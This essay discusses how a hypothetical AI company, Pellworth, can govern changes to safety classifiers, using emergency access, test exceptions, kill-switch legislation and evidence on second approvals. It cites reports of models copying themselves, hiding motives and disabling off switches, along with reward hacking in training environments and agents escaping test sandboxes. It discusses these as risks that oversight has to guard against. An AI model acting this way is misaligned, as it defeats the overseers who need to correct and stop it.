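Ruth proposes a change only to the test, and the safety team, which owns the test, decides whether to accept it. Because the classifier's threshold stays at 0.90, the team can run the old and new versions of the test on the same classifier, and any difference in the result must come from the test. If she changed the threshold and the test together, a pass could mean that the classifier was good enough or that the test had become easier.

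If the safety team needs time to decide, it can grant an exception that leaves out the 40 requests for 14 days. After that, the requests automatically count again unless the team renews the exception. PyTorch's disabled tests, by contrast, have no expiry date. The German figures are a good argument for automatic expiry, because workers left many guards defeated even though they could easily have restored them.

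A substitute check runs until the exception ends. For example, a chemist on the safety team might read the assistant's answers to the 40 requests before each release. Pellworth keeps a list that all its staff can read, showing every exception, who asked for it, who approved it, why, and when it ends. Forced merges and dismissed warnings go on the same list. If the team has renewed an exception six times, it has in effect dropped part of the test, and anyone at the company can ask why.

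Chemical plants and refineries have a similar rule. IEC 61511 is the international standard for the automatic systems that shut down a process when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Under the standard, if staff bypass one of these systems for a repair, the plant may keep running only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough in the meantime. One such measure might be an operator who watches the pressure gauge and can stop the process by hand.

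The comparison is limited because a plant engineer can often estimate how likely the pressure is to rise during a four-hour repair, while Pellworth has no such estimate for the requests that a weakened test would miss. Its substitute check should therefore stay close to the original. Rules of this kind can also be hard to apply. In the newer German survey, some respondents asked the insurers for instructions on working out permitted exceptions and substitute measures under TRBS 1112, the German technical rule on maintenance.

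### Do frozen tests preserve errors?

A test reflects what people believed when they wrote it, and their mistakes last longer if the test is slow to change. To pass the test on Ruth's 40 requests, the classifier must refuse teachers, so an engineer who wants a passing result will tune it to keep refusing them. Wrong tests can do worse harm in training. Anthropic found that environments a model can't solve without cheating contributed disproportionately to bad behaviour, so an environment with a broken scorer gives the model false feedback every time it runs.

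This is a strong argument against making tests permanent, but Pellworth's procedure lets anyone propose a correction. Its only restriction is that the author of a blocked change can't approve the correction. In training, staff can often safely take a suspect environment out of use without debate while they repair it, but withdrawing a release test lets changes through.

The objection is strongest when the safety team has no reason to hurry. Only Ruth's team hears from the teachers, so a request to correct the test could wait for months. Pellworth can set a time limit for an answer, after which the request goes to another named member of the safety team. It shouldn't approve unanswered requests automatically, because Ruth could then get a test changed by asking when everyone was busy. The company can also count how often the safety team agrees that a test was wrong, and should rewrite the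 test if that happens in most cases.

Some failures need to be fixed sooner than even a prompt answer would allow. If a broken safety test blocks the repair of a classifier that refuses questions about overdoses, two days is far too long to wait for an answer, and the whole safety team may be asleep.

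## Should anyone hold emergency authority?

Pellworth's classifier can fail at 3 a.m. in two opposite ways. It may start blocking everyone, including a parent whose child has swallowed painkillers, or letting everyone through, including people who want to make explosives. Somebody has to act before the office opens in either case, but the two failures call for different people with different powers.

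### Emergency access, step by step

Engineers call emergency access "break-glass" access, after fire alarms that anyone can set off by breaking a pane of glass, though not without being noticed. When Ruth is on call at Pellworth and needs this access, she opens a request, describes the fault and picks an action from a short menu. The system checks that she is on that night's rota and gives her a login that can perform only that action. It pages the safety team and everyone else on call, and records each of her commands in an audit log. The login expires after two hours. On the next working day, someone who wasn't involved in the incident compares what she did with the reason she gave.

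| | The filter blocks everyone | The filter lets everything through |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Ruth alone, to return to an approved version; Ruth and a second keyholder, to suspend a test | Any employee, alone |
| What the access unlocks | The last version approved under the current standard, or one repair with one test suspended | Taking the assistant offline or raising the threshold |
| When it ends | Automatically, after two hours | When two people approve a restart |
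| What the reviewer asks | Did she do only what the fault required? | Could staff have spotted the fault sooner? |

If the filter blocks everyone, Ruth should first try the last approved version. It has already passed the safety test, so using it skips no checks, and it is no looser than what her colleagues agreed to. But the old version may not work either, perhaps because a database it relies on has changed. Then she has to release a repair with the broken test suspended, which requires a second keyholder. In the earlier example with five keyholders, each had a 60% chance of answering within an hour at night. If Ruth is one of the five and already awake, her chance of reaching at least one of the other four within an hour is about 97%.

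For the other 3% of nights, Pellworth should prepare a fallback that any employee can switch on without approval. It could replace the assistant with a fixed page that lists the phone numbers for emergency services and the poison line. This would serve users poorly, but it would be safe because the page contains nothing from the model. Having this fallback also weakens the case for letting one person suspend a safety test.

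Ruth's login expires after two hours, but her repair would stay live unless Pellworth sets a limit on that too. If two people haven't approved the repair in the normal way by noon, the assistant should go back to the fixed page. An emergency stop should never expire like this, because the dangerous version would then return without anybody deciding it was safe. Restarting loosens a limit, so two people should have to approve it. OpenAI's agents reached the internet again one day after the company resumed its hacking tests in July 2026.

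The emergency route also has to work when the company's ordinary systems fail. On 4 October 2021 a mistaken command during maintenance cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet for about six hours and disabled the internal tools engineers would have used to repair the fault. Facebook had to send engineers to the buildings, where security measures meant to keep intruders out slowed them down. Facebook said afterwards that the delay was worth accepting for better protection on every other day. Pellworth could shorten such delays by running the emergency system on separate servers and practising with it every few months.

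### Why stopping should be easier than loosening

If each of Pellworth's 200 engineers could take the assistant offline alone, and each had a 0.5% chance a year of doing so wrongly, Pellworth would have one wrongful stop a year on average. Customers would complain within minutes, two people would restart the assistant, and the company would lose perhaps an hour of business.

If the same 200 people could each lower the threshold alone, one of them would also lower it wrongly once a year on average. That mistake would last longer, because customers wouldn't report it. Pellworth could restore the threshold, but it couldn't take back instructions that somebody had already copied.

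Many people can hold the power to take an AI system offline, and they need little evidence before using it. If an hour offline costs Pellworth $20,000 and a serious misuse of the assistant would do $50 million of harm, a one-hour stop that would prevent the misuse is worth its cost whenever the chance of misuse is above 1 in 2,500. Both figures are invented, and the second is very hard to estimate, but a person who waits for proof before stopping the system is almost certainly waiting too long.

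A company that follows this calculation could also stop its assistant too often. Someone who acted on every 1-in-2,500 suspicion would be wrong 2,499 times for each time they were right. Customers would leave, and the cost of an hour offline would rise well above $20,000. A thief with one stolen account, or an employee with a grudge, could take the assistant down repeatedly. Pellworth can limit this by suspending a person's access to the stop button after a second unexplained use, but it should not require approval for the first.

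Engineers also need to judge an action by its effect. Stopping a monitoring program counts as loosening, even though it switches something off. Pellworth has to measure "looser" against the last approved version. Otherwise, repairing a classifier that blocks everyone would count as loosening, because any repair lets more requests through than the broken version does.

### When stopping is dangerous

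Some systems have no safe off switch. A pilot can't stop an aircraft in mid-air, and a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, so its operators have to keep cooling it.

An AI system can get into a similar position once people depend on it. If Anthropic shut down Claude Mythos 5 while a customer was using it to repel an attack, the attackers would gain. But if somebody had stolen access and was attacking with it, leaving it on could be worse. The company can handle both cases by cutting off only the suspicious account, if it can tell the accounts apart.

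A hospital doctor who is refused access to an unconscious patient's allergy records may give a drug that kills the patient. Lillian Rostad's thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, argues that care is too unpredictable for strict access rules, and that clinicians must be able to bypass them in a crisis even at some loss of privacy. Snooping can't be undone either, but it usually does less harm than a death, so hospitals have good reason to let one clinician open a record without anyone else's approval.

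Pellworth shouldn't copy them on weapons instructions, where the worst outcome comes from the opposite mistake. But as in the hospital case, somebody has to decide in advance, for each service, which mistake is worse. That decision is difficult when one assistant serves both chemistry teachers and overdose victims. Pellworth could make it easier by giving medical questions their own classifier, so that staff can stop one classifier without stopping the other.

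### Pilots, reactor operators and hospitals

American aviation law gives emergency authority to one person, the pilot in command. Under 14 CFR 91.3, a pilot who faces an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action may break any of the general operating rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency", without prior approval. The pilot must send the regulator a written report afterwards if asked.

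This arrangement suits a cockpit better than an AI company. A pilot often has seconds to act and nobody to consult except the crew. The pilot is also aboard and so shares the danger of a reckless decision, whereas Ruth would probably be far away if she loosened the classifier and someone built a bomb.

The rules for nuclear plants are stricter. In an emergency, 10 CFR 50.54(x) lets a plant depart from its licence only when immediate action is needed to protect public health and safety, and no permitted action that would protect the public adequately is immediately apparent. Under 50.54(y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand. The plant must then notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as soon as practical, and within an hour at most.

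The most useful part of the clause for Pellworth is its limit on the reasons for using it. Reactor operators can't use it to avoid an expensive shutdown. If Pellworth defined an emergency as a danger to people, Ruth could use emergency access when the assistant refuses to answer questions about overdoses, but the head of product couldn't use it to meet a launch date. A fix for an outage that costs only money would have to wait for ordinary approval.

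If emergency access is too easy to use, it can become routine. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined access logs from a hospital's electronic patient records, where staff could use an exception mechanism to open records outside their normal permissions. Staff used it in ways "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". The study covered one system, and its users were reading records, whereas Ruth wants to change software. But the pattern resembles the defeated machine guards in German factories, and it probably has a similar cause: if the normal permissions don't fit the work, people will use the emergency route every day.

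Frequent use also makes review impossible. If Pellworth's engineers invoked emergency access 2,000 times a month and each review took 15 minutes, reviewers would need 500 hours, or about three people's full working time. In practice, they would stop reading the records. Pellworth should therefore count the uses and treat a rising count as a sign that its ordinary permissions are wrong. If engineers keep using emergency access to restart one program, their ordinary permissions should include that restart.

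Google tries to keep emergencies rare by giving people few other reasons to touch live systems. Under an approach its engineers call Zero Touch Prod, every change to a live system must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an audited emergency route. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), a book by Google engineers, advises companies to restrict that route to the few people responsible for keeping a service running, monitor each use closely, and test the route regularly, because an untested emergency login may have expired by the time someone needs it. As with the launch check on Borg, outsiders can't tell how often Google's engineers use the emergency route, so they can't tell whether Google has avoided the hospital's problem.

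### Emergency clauses in AI companies' policies

AI companies have also written exceptions into their safety policies, but these concern whole models and rival companies, and decisions about them take weeks. The best-known is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that in the original policy Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

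The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a situation in which a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI would help in the defence. Anthropic said it could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions in such a case. It would do so only in consultation with government authorities, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. The policy did not set an end date for the exception or say who at Anthropic would decide to use it.

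By October 2024 the policy had a broader exception. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The company reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government for regulation.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and has no emergency clause. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. Because the policy makes no unconditional promise to pause, an exception for emergencies is hardly necessary.

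Anthropic's remaining promises depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic is clearly in the lead with such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match those measures, and delay if it has to. Anthropic judges for itself which situation it is in, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

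The current policy makes stopping easier than loosening protections in two respects. First, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. Second, it needs more people's approval to go ahead on the ground that rivals are dangerous too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve its risk reports. If comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must also explicitly approve the report. Anthropic also promises to report noteworthy departures from the protections it has described, including temporary ones. But it publishes risk reports only every three to six months, whereas a nuclear plant must report a departure within an hour.

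Anthropic may revise the policy soon. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the company told American regulators on 10 November that it had met the automated-research threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model did not seem to meet the threshold. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, added that the company was considering changing the policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

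OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework (last rewritten in April 2025), also lets the company adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, but the clause sets no end date for the change.

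Anthropic gives the main argument for such clauses. If careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument is serious, but it depends on companies judging one another accurately from outside. Suppose two companies' safeguards both deserve 100 points, but each company underrates the other's by 20 because some are secret. Each then lowers its own safeguards to 5 points above its estimate of the other's. The first sees its rival at 80 and drops to 85. The second sees the first at 65 and drops to 70. The first then sees 50 and drops to 55. At every step, each company sincerely believes that it is the more careful one. OpenAI's condition that it share information to validate its claim would help only if the rival does the same.

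Such decisions also don't need to be made in a hurry. After a rival's launch, a company can take a week to ask its board, outside experts and a regulator whether the launch has really changed anything. A clause like this should therefore require more approvals than Ruth's emergency login. It should also have an end date, after which the old safeguards return automatically unless the same people renew their approval.

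OpenAI may remove its clause. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI still applied the existing version when it gave the Astra model its first "Critical" cybersecurity rating. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards, but it doesn't seem to have published a new framework.

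### Should an AI agent act alone in a crisis?

The best argument for letting an AI agent respond by itself is that agents work much faster than people can answer a page. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a monitoring system that passes suspicious activity to automated investigators and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting it. That is quick for a human team, but an agent already on the internet can do a lot in half an hour. Automated defence has also worked at least once. Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* reports that Hugging Face used AI-assisted defences to detect and stop the July attack.

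The asymmetry between stopping and loosening also applies to agents. An agent could pause a test or cut off an account by itself, because people can reverse both. How much it may stop at once should depend on how often it is wrong. Suppose an agent watches 5,000 tests a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones. It will pause about five harmless tests a day and one dangerous test every two days, so only about 9% of its pauses will be correct. That is acceptable if each pause delays one test for an hour. If each pause shut down the whole research network, staff would soon switch the agent off.

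Letting an agent loosen safeguards on its own is much harder to defend. Someone who wanted dangerous answers could try to convince the agent there was an emergency, for instance by flooding it with fake messages from overdose victims. The agent might also be the system the safeguards are meant to restrain. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that developers have already caught models copying themselves, hiding their motives and disabling their off switches. If an agent has permission to relax its own limits in a crisis, investigators will struggle to tell a malfunction from a permitted act.

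The difficult case is a night when the classifier refuses overdose questions and no human answers. An agent that can't loosen any limits could still switch to the fixed page, keep paging people, and restore the last approved version. Restoring that version needs no new judgement about safety, because people already made one when they approved it. Beyond that, the agent should wait for a person. Some callers might get worse help as a result, and Pellworth can reduce that harm by paying more people to be on call.

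### Should a government be able to intervene?

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use it after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

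Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* gives more detail. The secretary could act if, for example, an AI system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, altered its own safety restrictions without authorisation, or caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. Orders would have to be proportionate to the danger, so officials might first require a company to cut computing power or disable one ability. The company would carry out the order itself, and the government would get no direct access to its servers. Developers would also have to preserve the model's weights and records. A hasty shutdown can otherwise destroy evidence of what went wrong. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

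The bill is fairly well designed in light of the asymmetry, because it lets the government restrict systems but not loosen their safeguards. Developers might also have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version, which partly answers the objection that stopping can be dangerous. A wrongful stop would do much more harm than at Pellworth, though, because thousands of businesses might rely on the model. A secretary could also misuse the power against a company that had annoyed the administration.

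The opponents mostly doubt that it would work. In *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), an article in the American magazine *Reason*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough to deal with intrusions. He also worried that companies would comply with the law and then stop competing on safety. Timothy Laseter, a professor of practice at the University of Virginia's business school, told Buie-Moltz that companies might hide vulnerabilities if reporting them could trigger a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker pointed to product recalls, where firms need both encouragement to disclose defects and a credible penalty for failing to act.

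The July break-in supports Thierer's point about speed, because the main attack ended six days before OpenAI began stopping its tests. An order from the secretary would have come too late. OpenAI could already stop the tests, so requiring it to keep that ability would have changed nothing. Some of the models involved were unreleased, and the bill might not have covered them. According to Anadolu, it applies to companies that offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

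The case for the bill is stronger where a company knows about a danger and refuses to stop, perhaps because a launch is worth billions. Nobody inside a company can reliably overrule its chief executive at such a moment, but a government order could. The power to act before the danger arises might help more. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants regulators to be able to block the release, and even the training, of models that pose unacceptable risks. Amodei made the proposal on 30 November, when he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

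U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) was introduced in the House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July and, as far as the official record shows, has not advanced since. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

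## Does a second approval catch mistakes, and what does it cost?

Most of Pellworth's limits depend on a second person. Owen approves Ruth's proposals, another keyholder agrees before she suspends a test at night, and two people approve a restart after an emergency stop. These approvals take time every week, and they catch mistakes only if the second person notices them.

Suppose Pellworth's engineers propose 10,000 changes a year and 2% of them, or 200, are harmful. An attentive reviewer who misses 30% of the harmful changes lets 60 through. If he approves a quarter of all changes unread, he lets through the 50 harmful changes in that quarter and 30% of the other 150, for a total of 95.

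Even the hurried reviewer stops more than half of the harmful changes. Ruth may take less care once she knows that Owen will check her changes, but the share of harmful proposals would have to rise from 2% to more than 4.2% before Pellworth was worse off than with no reviewer.

No AI company seems to have published percentages like these, and there is no known controlled study of second approval at an AI developer. The evidence comes from hospitals, laboratory experiments and surveys of people who build ordinary software.

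### Shared assumptions

If Owen and a second reviewer each missed 30% of the harmful changes independently, both would miss only 9% (30% of 30%). Two people on one team are rarely that independent. If everyone on Ruth's team believes that the 1,000 requests in the safety test are out of date, a harmful change that relies on this belief will get past all of them. The table shows how many of the 200 harmful changes get through if none, a third or all of each reviewer's misses come from beliefs the whole team shares.

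| Reviewers | No misses shared | A third shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 18 | 29 | 60 |
| 3 | 5 | 22 | 60 |

In the middle column, even forty reviewers from the same team would let 20 harmful changes through. Pellworth would do better to find one reviewer who doesn't share the team's beliefs.

Reviewers may also rely on each other. If Owen and a colleague each approve half of the changes unread, trusting the other to have looked, each misses 65% of the harmful ones. Even if their misses are independent, 42% of the harmful changes get past both. That is about 85 changes, compared with 60 for one attentive reviewer. On these assumptions, two reviewers let through more harmful changes than one attentive reviewer once each of them skips more than about 35% of the changes.

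### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. For *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama and four colleagues searched five databases for studies of the practice. They found 13 and rated only three of them as good. Four of the 13 are the most informative about errors:

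| Study | Sample | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial on Australian geriatric wards, 1992 | 129,234 doses | 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse, 2.12 with two | Relied partly on staff to report errors |
| Randomised trial in an American hospital, 2016 | 5,238 insulin injections | No significant difference after adjusting for which nurse gave the injection | Nurses reported their own errors in one group, while researchers read the records in the other |
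| Randomised trial with a simulated patient, 2018 | 43 pairs of nurses | With a single check, 9% noticed a wrong dose and 54% a wrong drug; with a double check, 33% and 100% | The two groups gave different drugs |
| Observation in a Finnish hospital, 2015 | 1,058 doses | Odds of an error 56% lower with a double check | Nobody chose at random which doses to check |

Koyama rated the last two as good, and their results agree in direction, but the simulated trial was so small that its result for the wrong dose could easily be chance. Two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the wrong dose. Ruth's threshold of 0.60 resembles a wrong dose more than a wrong drug, because it is a plausible number in the right place. The largest trial found a difference of less than one error per 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*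 reports that the researchers who ran that trial questioned whether so small an effect mattered clinically.

In a later study, nurses rarely carried out a compulsory check the way hospital policy required. In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney and recorded 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observers' records with the patients' charts. For 3,563 of the doses, policy required an independent check, in which a second nurse verified the medicine without first hearing the details from the first. Nurses did this for 36 doses, while for 3,296, or 92.5%, the first nurse told the second some of the details beforehand.

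Where a second check was required, nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they completed it and 71 when they skipped it or left it incomplete. These rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except errors of timing. Where the second check was optional, nurses chose to have one for 416 of 1,577 doses. They made 29 errors per 100 doses with the check and 37 without it, a difference that remained statistically significant after adjustment.

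One explanation is that a nurse who asks for help is unsure about something, so her colleague has a reason to look hard. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. But they also asked more when they weren't doing two things at once, so calmer conditions may explain some of the difference. Pellworth couldn't rely on voluntary checks anyway, because Ruth is sure that 0.60 is right.

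The Sydney result is about the checks nurses actually carry out. Only 36 of them were independent, too few for the researchers to tell whether independent checking works. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American nonprofit, agreed that good studies are scarce but urged hospitals to keep using independent checks judiciously. That is reasonable on the evidence, though independent checks won't protect many patients if a hospital can't get its nurses to do them.

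Second checks seem to be especially unreliable in emergencies. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers observed 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step and didn't notice the error. This is a reason to plan Pellworth's night-time approvals carefully, since the second keyholder will often have just woken up.

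### When both approvers gain

Companies also require second approvals to stop deliberate wrongdoing, on the theory that a dishonest employee would have to recruit an accomplice. Auditors and anti-corruption bodies call this the four-eyes principle.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) tested the principle with 192 participants in Munich. One player, playing a firm, could offer a bribe to another, playing an official. An official who accepted could then do the firm a favour, which earned the firm 16 units of money, cost the official 4 and cost outsiders 24. The instructions used neutral language, and the same people played together for ten rounds. With a single official, 25% of the possible deals went through.

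Schikora then replaced the official with a pair. The two decided separately, tried again if they disagreed, and could exchange messages for a minute if they still disagreed. If they never agreed, the honest choice stood, so either could veto a corrupt deal. Fewer deals should have gone through if the two had decided independently, but 47% did when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they split it. Schikora concluded that pairs were better than individuals at working out that a steady exchange of bribes and favours paid the most over ten rounds.

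Bühren, Li and colleagues also found more corruption when groups decided than when individuals did (*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, 2015). Their 504 participants were students in China and Germany, according to the published data set (Li, Bühren and Frank, *Converted data*, 2015).

Two approvers who talk to each other may stop acting as separate checks. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, compared pairs of officials who could chat for 30 seconds with pairs who couldn't. Without the chat, each official accepted about half of the bribes, and both officials in a pair accepted 25% of them, as expected if they decided independently. With the chat, each official accepted slightly more, 52%, but both accepted 41%, because the two now usually made the same choice. This is a student's seminar paper with 177 participants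 who played for snacks, so it is weak evidence.

Horten contrasts these results with an experiment in which two players on the briber's side had to agree, without communicating, before they could offer a bribe. The rule made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

These experiments don't show that a second approver makes corruption worse in a real company, because the players were anonymous, the sums were small, and Schikora's officials faced no inspector and no risk of losing a job. But they do give reason to doubt that people will use a veto just because they have one. In all the games where corruption rose, the second person profited from saying yes. Ruth and Owen would be in the same position if both earned a bonus for an on-time launch. A second approval would therefore be more useful to Pellworth if it came from a safety engineer whose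 pay doesn't depend on the launch date.

### What makes a check work?

Independence has the largest effect in the arithmetic, and the Sydney nurses almost never achieved it. Owen has the same difficulty. If Ruth's proposal opens with "Lowers the threshold to stop false refusals; the failing test uses old data", he starts from her reasoning and will probably reach the same conclusion. Pellworth could show him the changed line and ask him to write down what he expects it to do before he can read her explanation. Or he could run the new threshold on requests he has picked himself.

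Reviewers also need time. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of double-checking, ten of which examined why nurses skip or weaken it. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, having no second nurse nearby, and a belief that the check wasn't needed. They concluded that the failures largely reflect nurses' working conditions. Even when people do a check, they can skip most of it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise for hospital staff, participants carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double check. If Pellworth asks Owen to review forty proposals a week on top of a full workload, it should expect similar lapses.

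A reviewer who has time must also know what to look for. Physicists who check radiotherapy plans do something fairly close to code review, since they search a technical document for other people's or software's errors. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, eight physicists each checked 20 plans generated by software. Working unaided, they found 27 of 40 errors (68%) and missed 32%, close to the 30% assumed for Owen. With a checklist written for the purpose, they found 35 of 40 (88%).

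The checklist came in the second half of the experiment, so practice may account for some of the improvement. A separate test with 14 trainees, only some of whom got the checklist, found a similar gain (70% with it, 53% without), but with so few people the difference wasn't statistically significant. The physicists also saw one error for every two plans, whereas Owen would read about fifty proposals for each harmful one. People tend to be worse at spotting things they seldom see, so his miss rate could well be higher than theirs.

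The first question on a checklist for Owen could be what the new version lets through that the old one stopped. The checklist should be short, and the safety team should own it, because otherwise the people making changes will gradually remove the awkward items.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to say no. Koyama noted that a junior nurse might not correct a more senior nurse's error, and that researchers saw this in the simulated trial. If Ruth is Owen's team leader and writes his annual assessment, he may see that 0.60 is too low and approve it anyway. A better arrangement would let Owen pass a proposal to the safety team without giving a reason, so he never has to refuse his boss.

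Studies haven't yet shown how much each of these conditions contributes. Zhao and colleagues found that training combined with reminders, continuing feedback and barcode-based auditing got more nurses to do the check, but they described the evaluations as limited and inconsistent. Getting more nurses to do the check also doesn't guarantee fewer errors.

### What does the delay buy?

In Sydney, a second check took the checking nurse 6.4 minutes on average, not counting the time her colleague spent finding her. Across the whole hospital, these compulsory checks took about 133 hours of nursing time a day, at a cost of 2.7 million Australian dollars a year, and had no measurable effect on errors.

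Suppose a review at Pellworth takes half an hour. Reviewing 10,000 changes then takes 5,000 hours, or about three people working full time for a year. The attentive reviewer catches 140 harmful changes, so each catch takes about 36 hours. If Pellworth also reviews lower-risk changes, of which only 1 in 1,000 is harmful, each catch among them takes about 714 hours. Checking everything equally is therefore wasteful, and it leaves reviewers with less attention for the dangerous changes. But it is hard to know which changes are dangerous. For example, xAI's July 2025 update changed Grok's prompt through code that didn't look like a prompt.

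The best-known evidence about the cost of delay comes from DORA, a research programme now owned by Google that surveys people who work in software. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that approval by people outside the team, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, is associated with worse delivery performance. It found no evidence that more formal outside review is associated with a lower share of failed changes. According to DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, heavyweight approval hurts both stability and speed, while a clearly understood process improves both and reduces burnout. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, called outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all".

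These findings come from surveys, so they can't establish cause and effect. Companies with fragile systems may set up approval boards because their changes keep failing. The surveys count a change as failed if it disrupts the service and needs a repair. A change that made a classifier let through too many weapons requests would count as a success, because the service would keep running smoothly. DORA's result is good evidence that distant approval is slow and doesn't prevent outages, but it provides very little evidence about changes that weaken a safeguard.

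The result also isn't evidence against Owen, because DORA (2019) recommends replacing heavyweight approval with review by colleagues during development, alongside automated checks. It is more of a concern for Pellworth's safety team, which is outside Ruth's team and could turn into the sort of board DORA warns about. The safety team can reduce that risk by reviewing only changes to the safeguards, answering within hours, and employing people who understand the classifier.

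Critics of approval boards often cite their high approval rates, but these are weak evidence against the boards. If 2% of changes are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 98%. According to a summary on sysdesign-wiki, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority examined about a million changes across several firms and found that boards approved more than 90% of the major ones. Some boards rejected no changes in 2019, which is more suspicious, but only if they saw hundreds of changes and their members didn't send the bad ones back informally.

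Delay has effects that don't appear in such counts. If every approval takes a day, Ruth will put ten edits into one proposal, making the single digit that matters harder to see. She may also learn which colleagues approve fastest. Zhao and colleagues cite interviews in which nurses described similar adjustments, such as deliberately skipping the check when the risk seemed low or they trusted their own accuracy.

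### Mistakes nobody makes

Supporters of second approval can reply that most of these studies don't measure deterrence. The studies count the errors a checker catches, or the errors left afterwards, but seldom the changes, including sabotage, that somebody decided not to propose because a colleague would read them.

Some evidence supports this reply. In *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 2,506 participants in nine countries. Some participants knew that a "Monitor" might detect, report and penalise a bribe. Bribery fell substantially when the Monitor was present, which Alysandratos and colleagues attribute to people expecting the Monitor to expose them. Schikora's second official shared in the deal, whereas the Monitor's job was to report it. That difference may explain much of why corruption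 rose in Schikora's experiment and fell in this one. It suggests that an approver deters misconduct when the person seeking approval expects to be reported, which is less likely between close colleagues.

Honest people may also work more carefully when someone is watching. In the 1992 trial on the geriatric wards, errors fell on every ward during the study, whichever kind of check the nurses were using. Koyama treats this as a flaw in the trial because it makes the kinds of check harder to compare, but a company would welcome the effect. It might wear off once staff got used to the checks or noticed that reviewers weren't reading their work.

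A required approval also guards against stolen accounts and leaves a record, two benefits that the hospital studies and bribery games don't measure. But the record doesn't show how carefully anybody checked. Zhao and colleagues make this point about signatures, and it also applies to clicks on an approval button.

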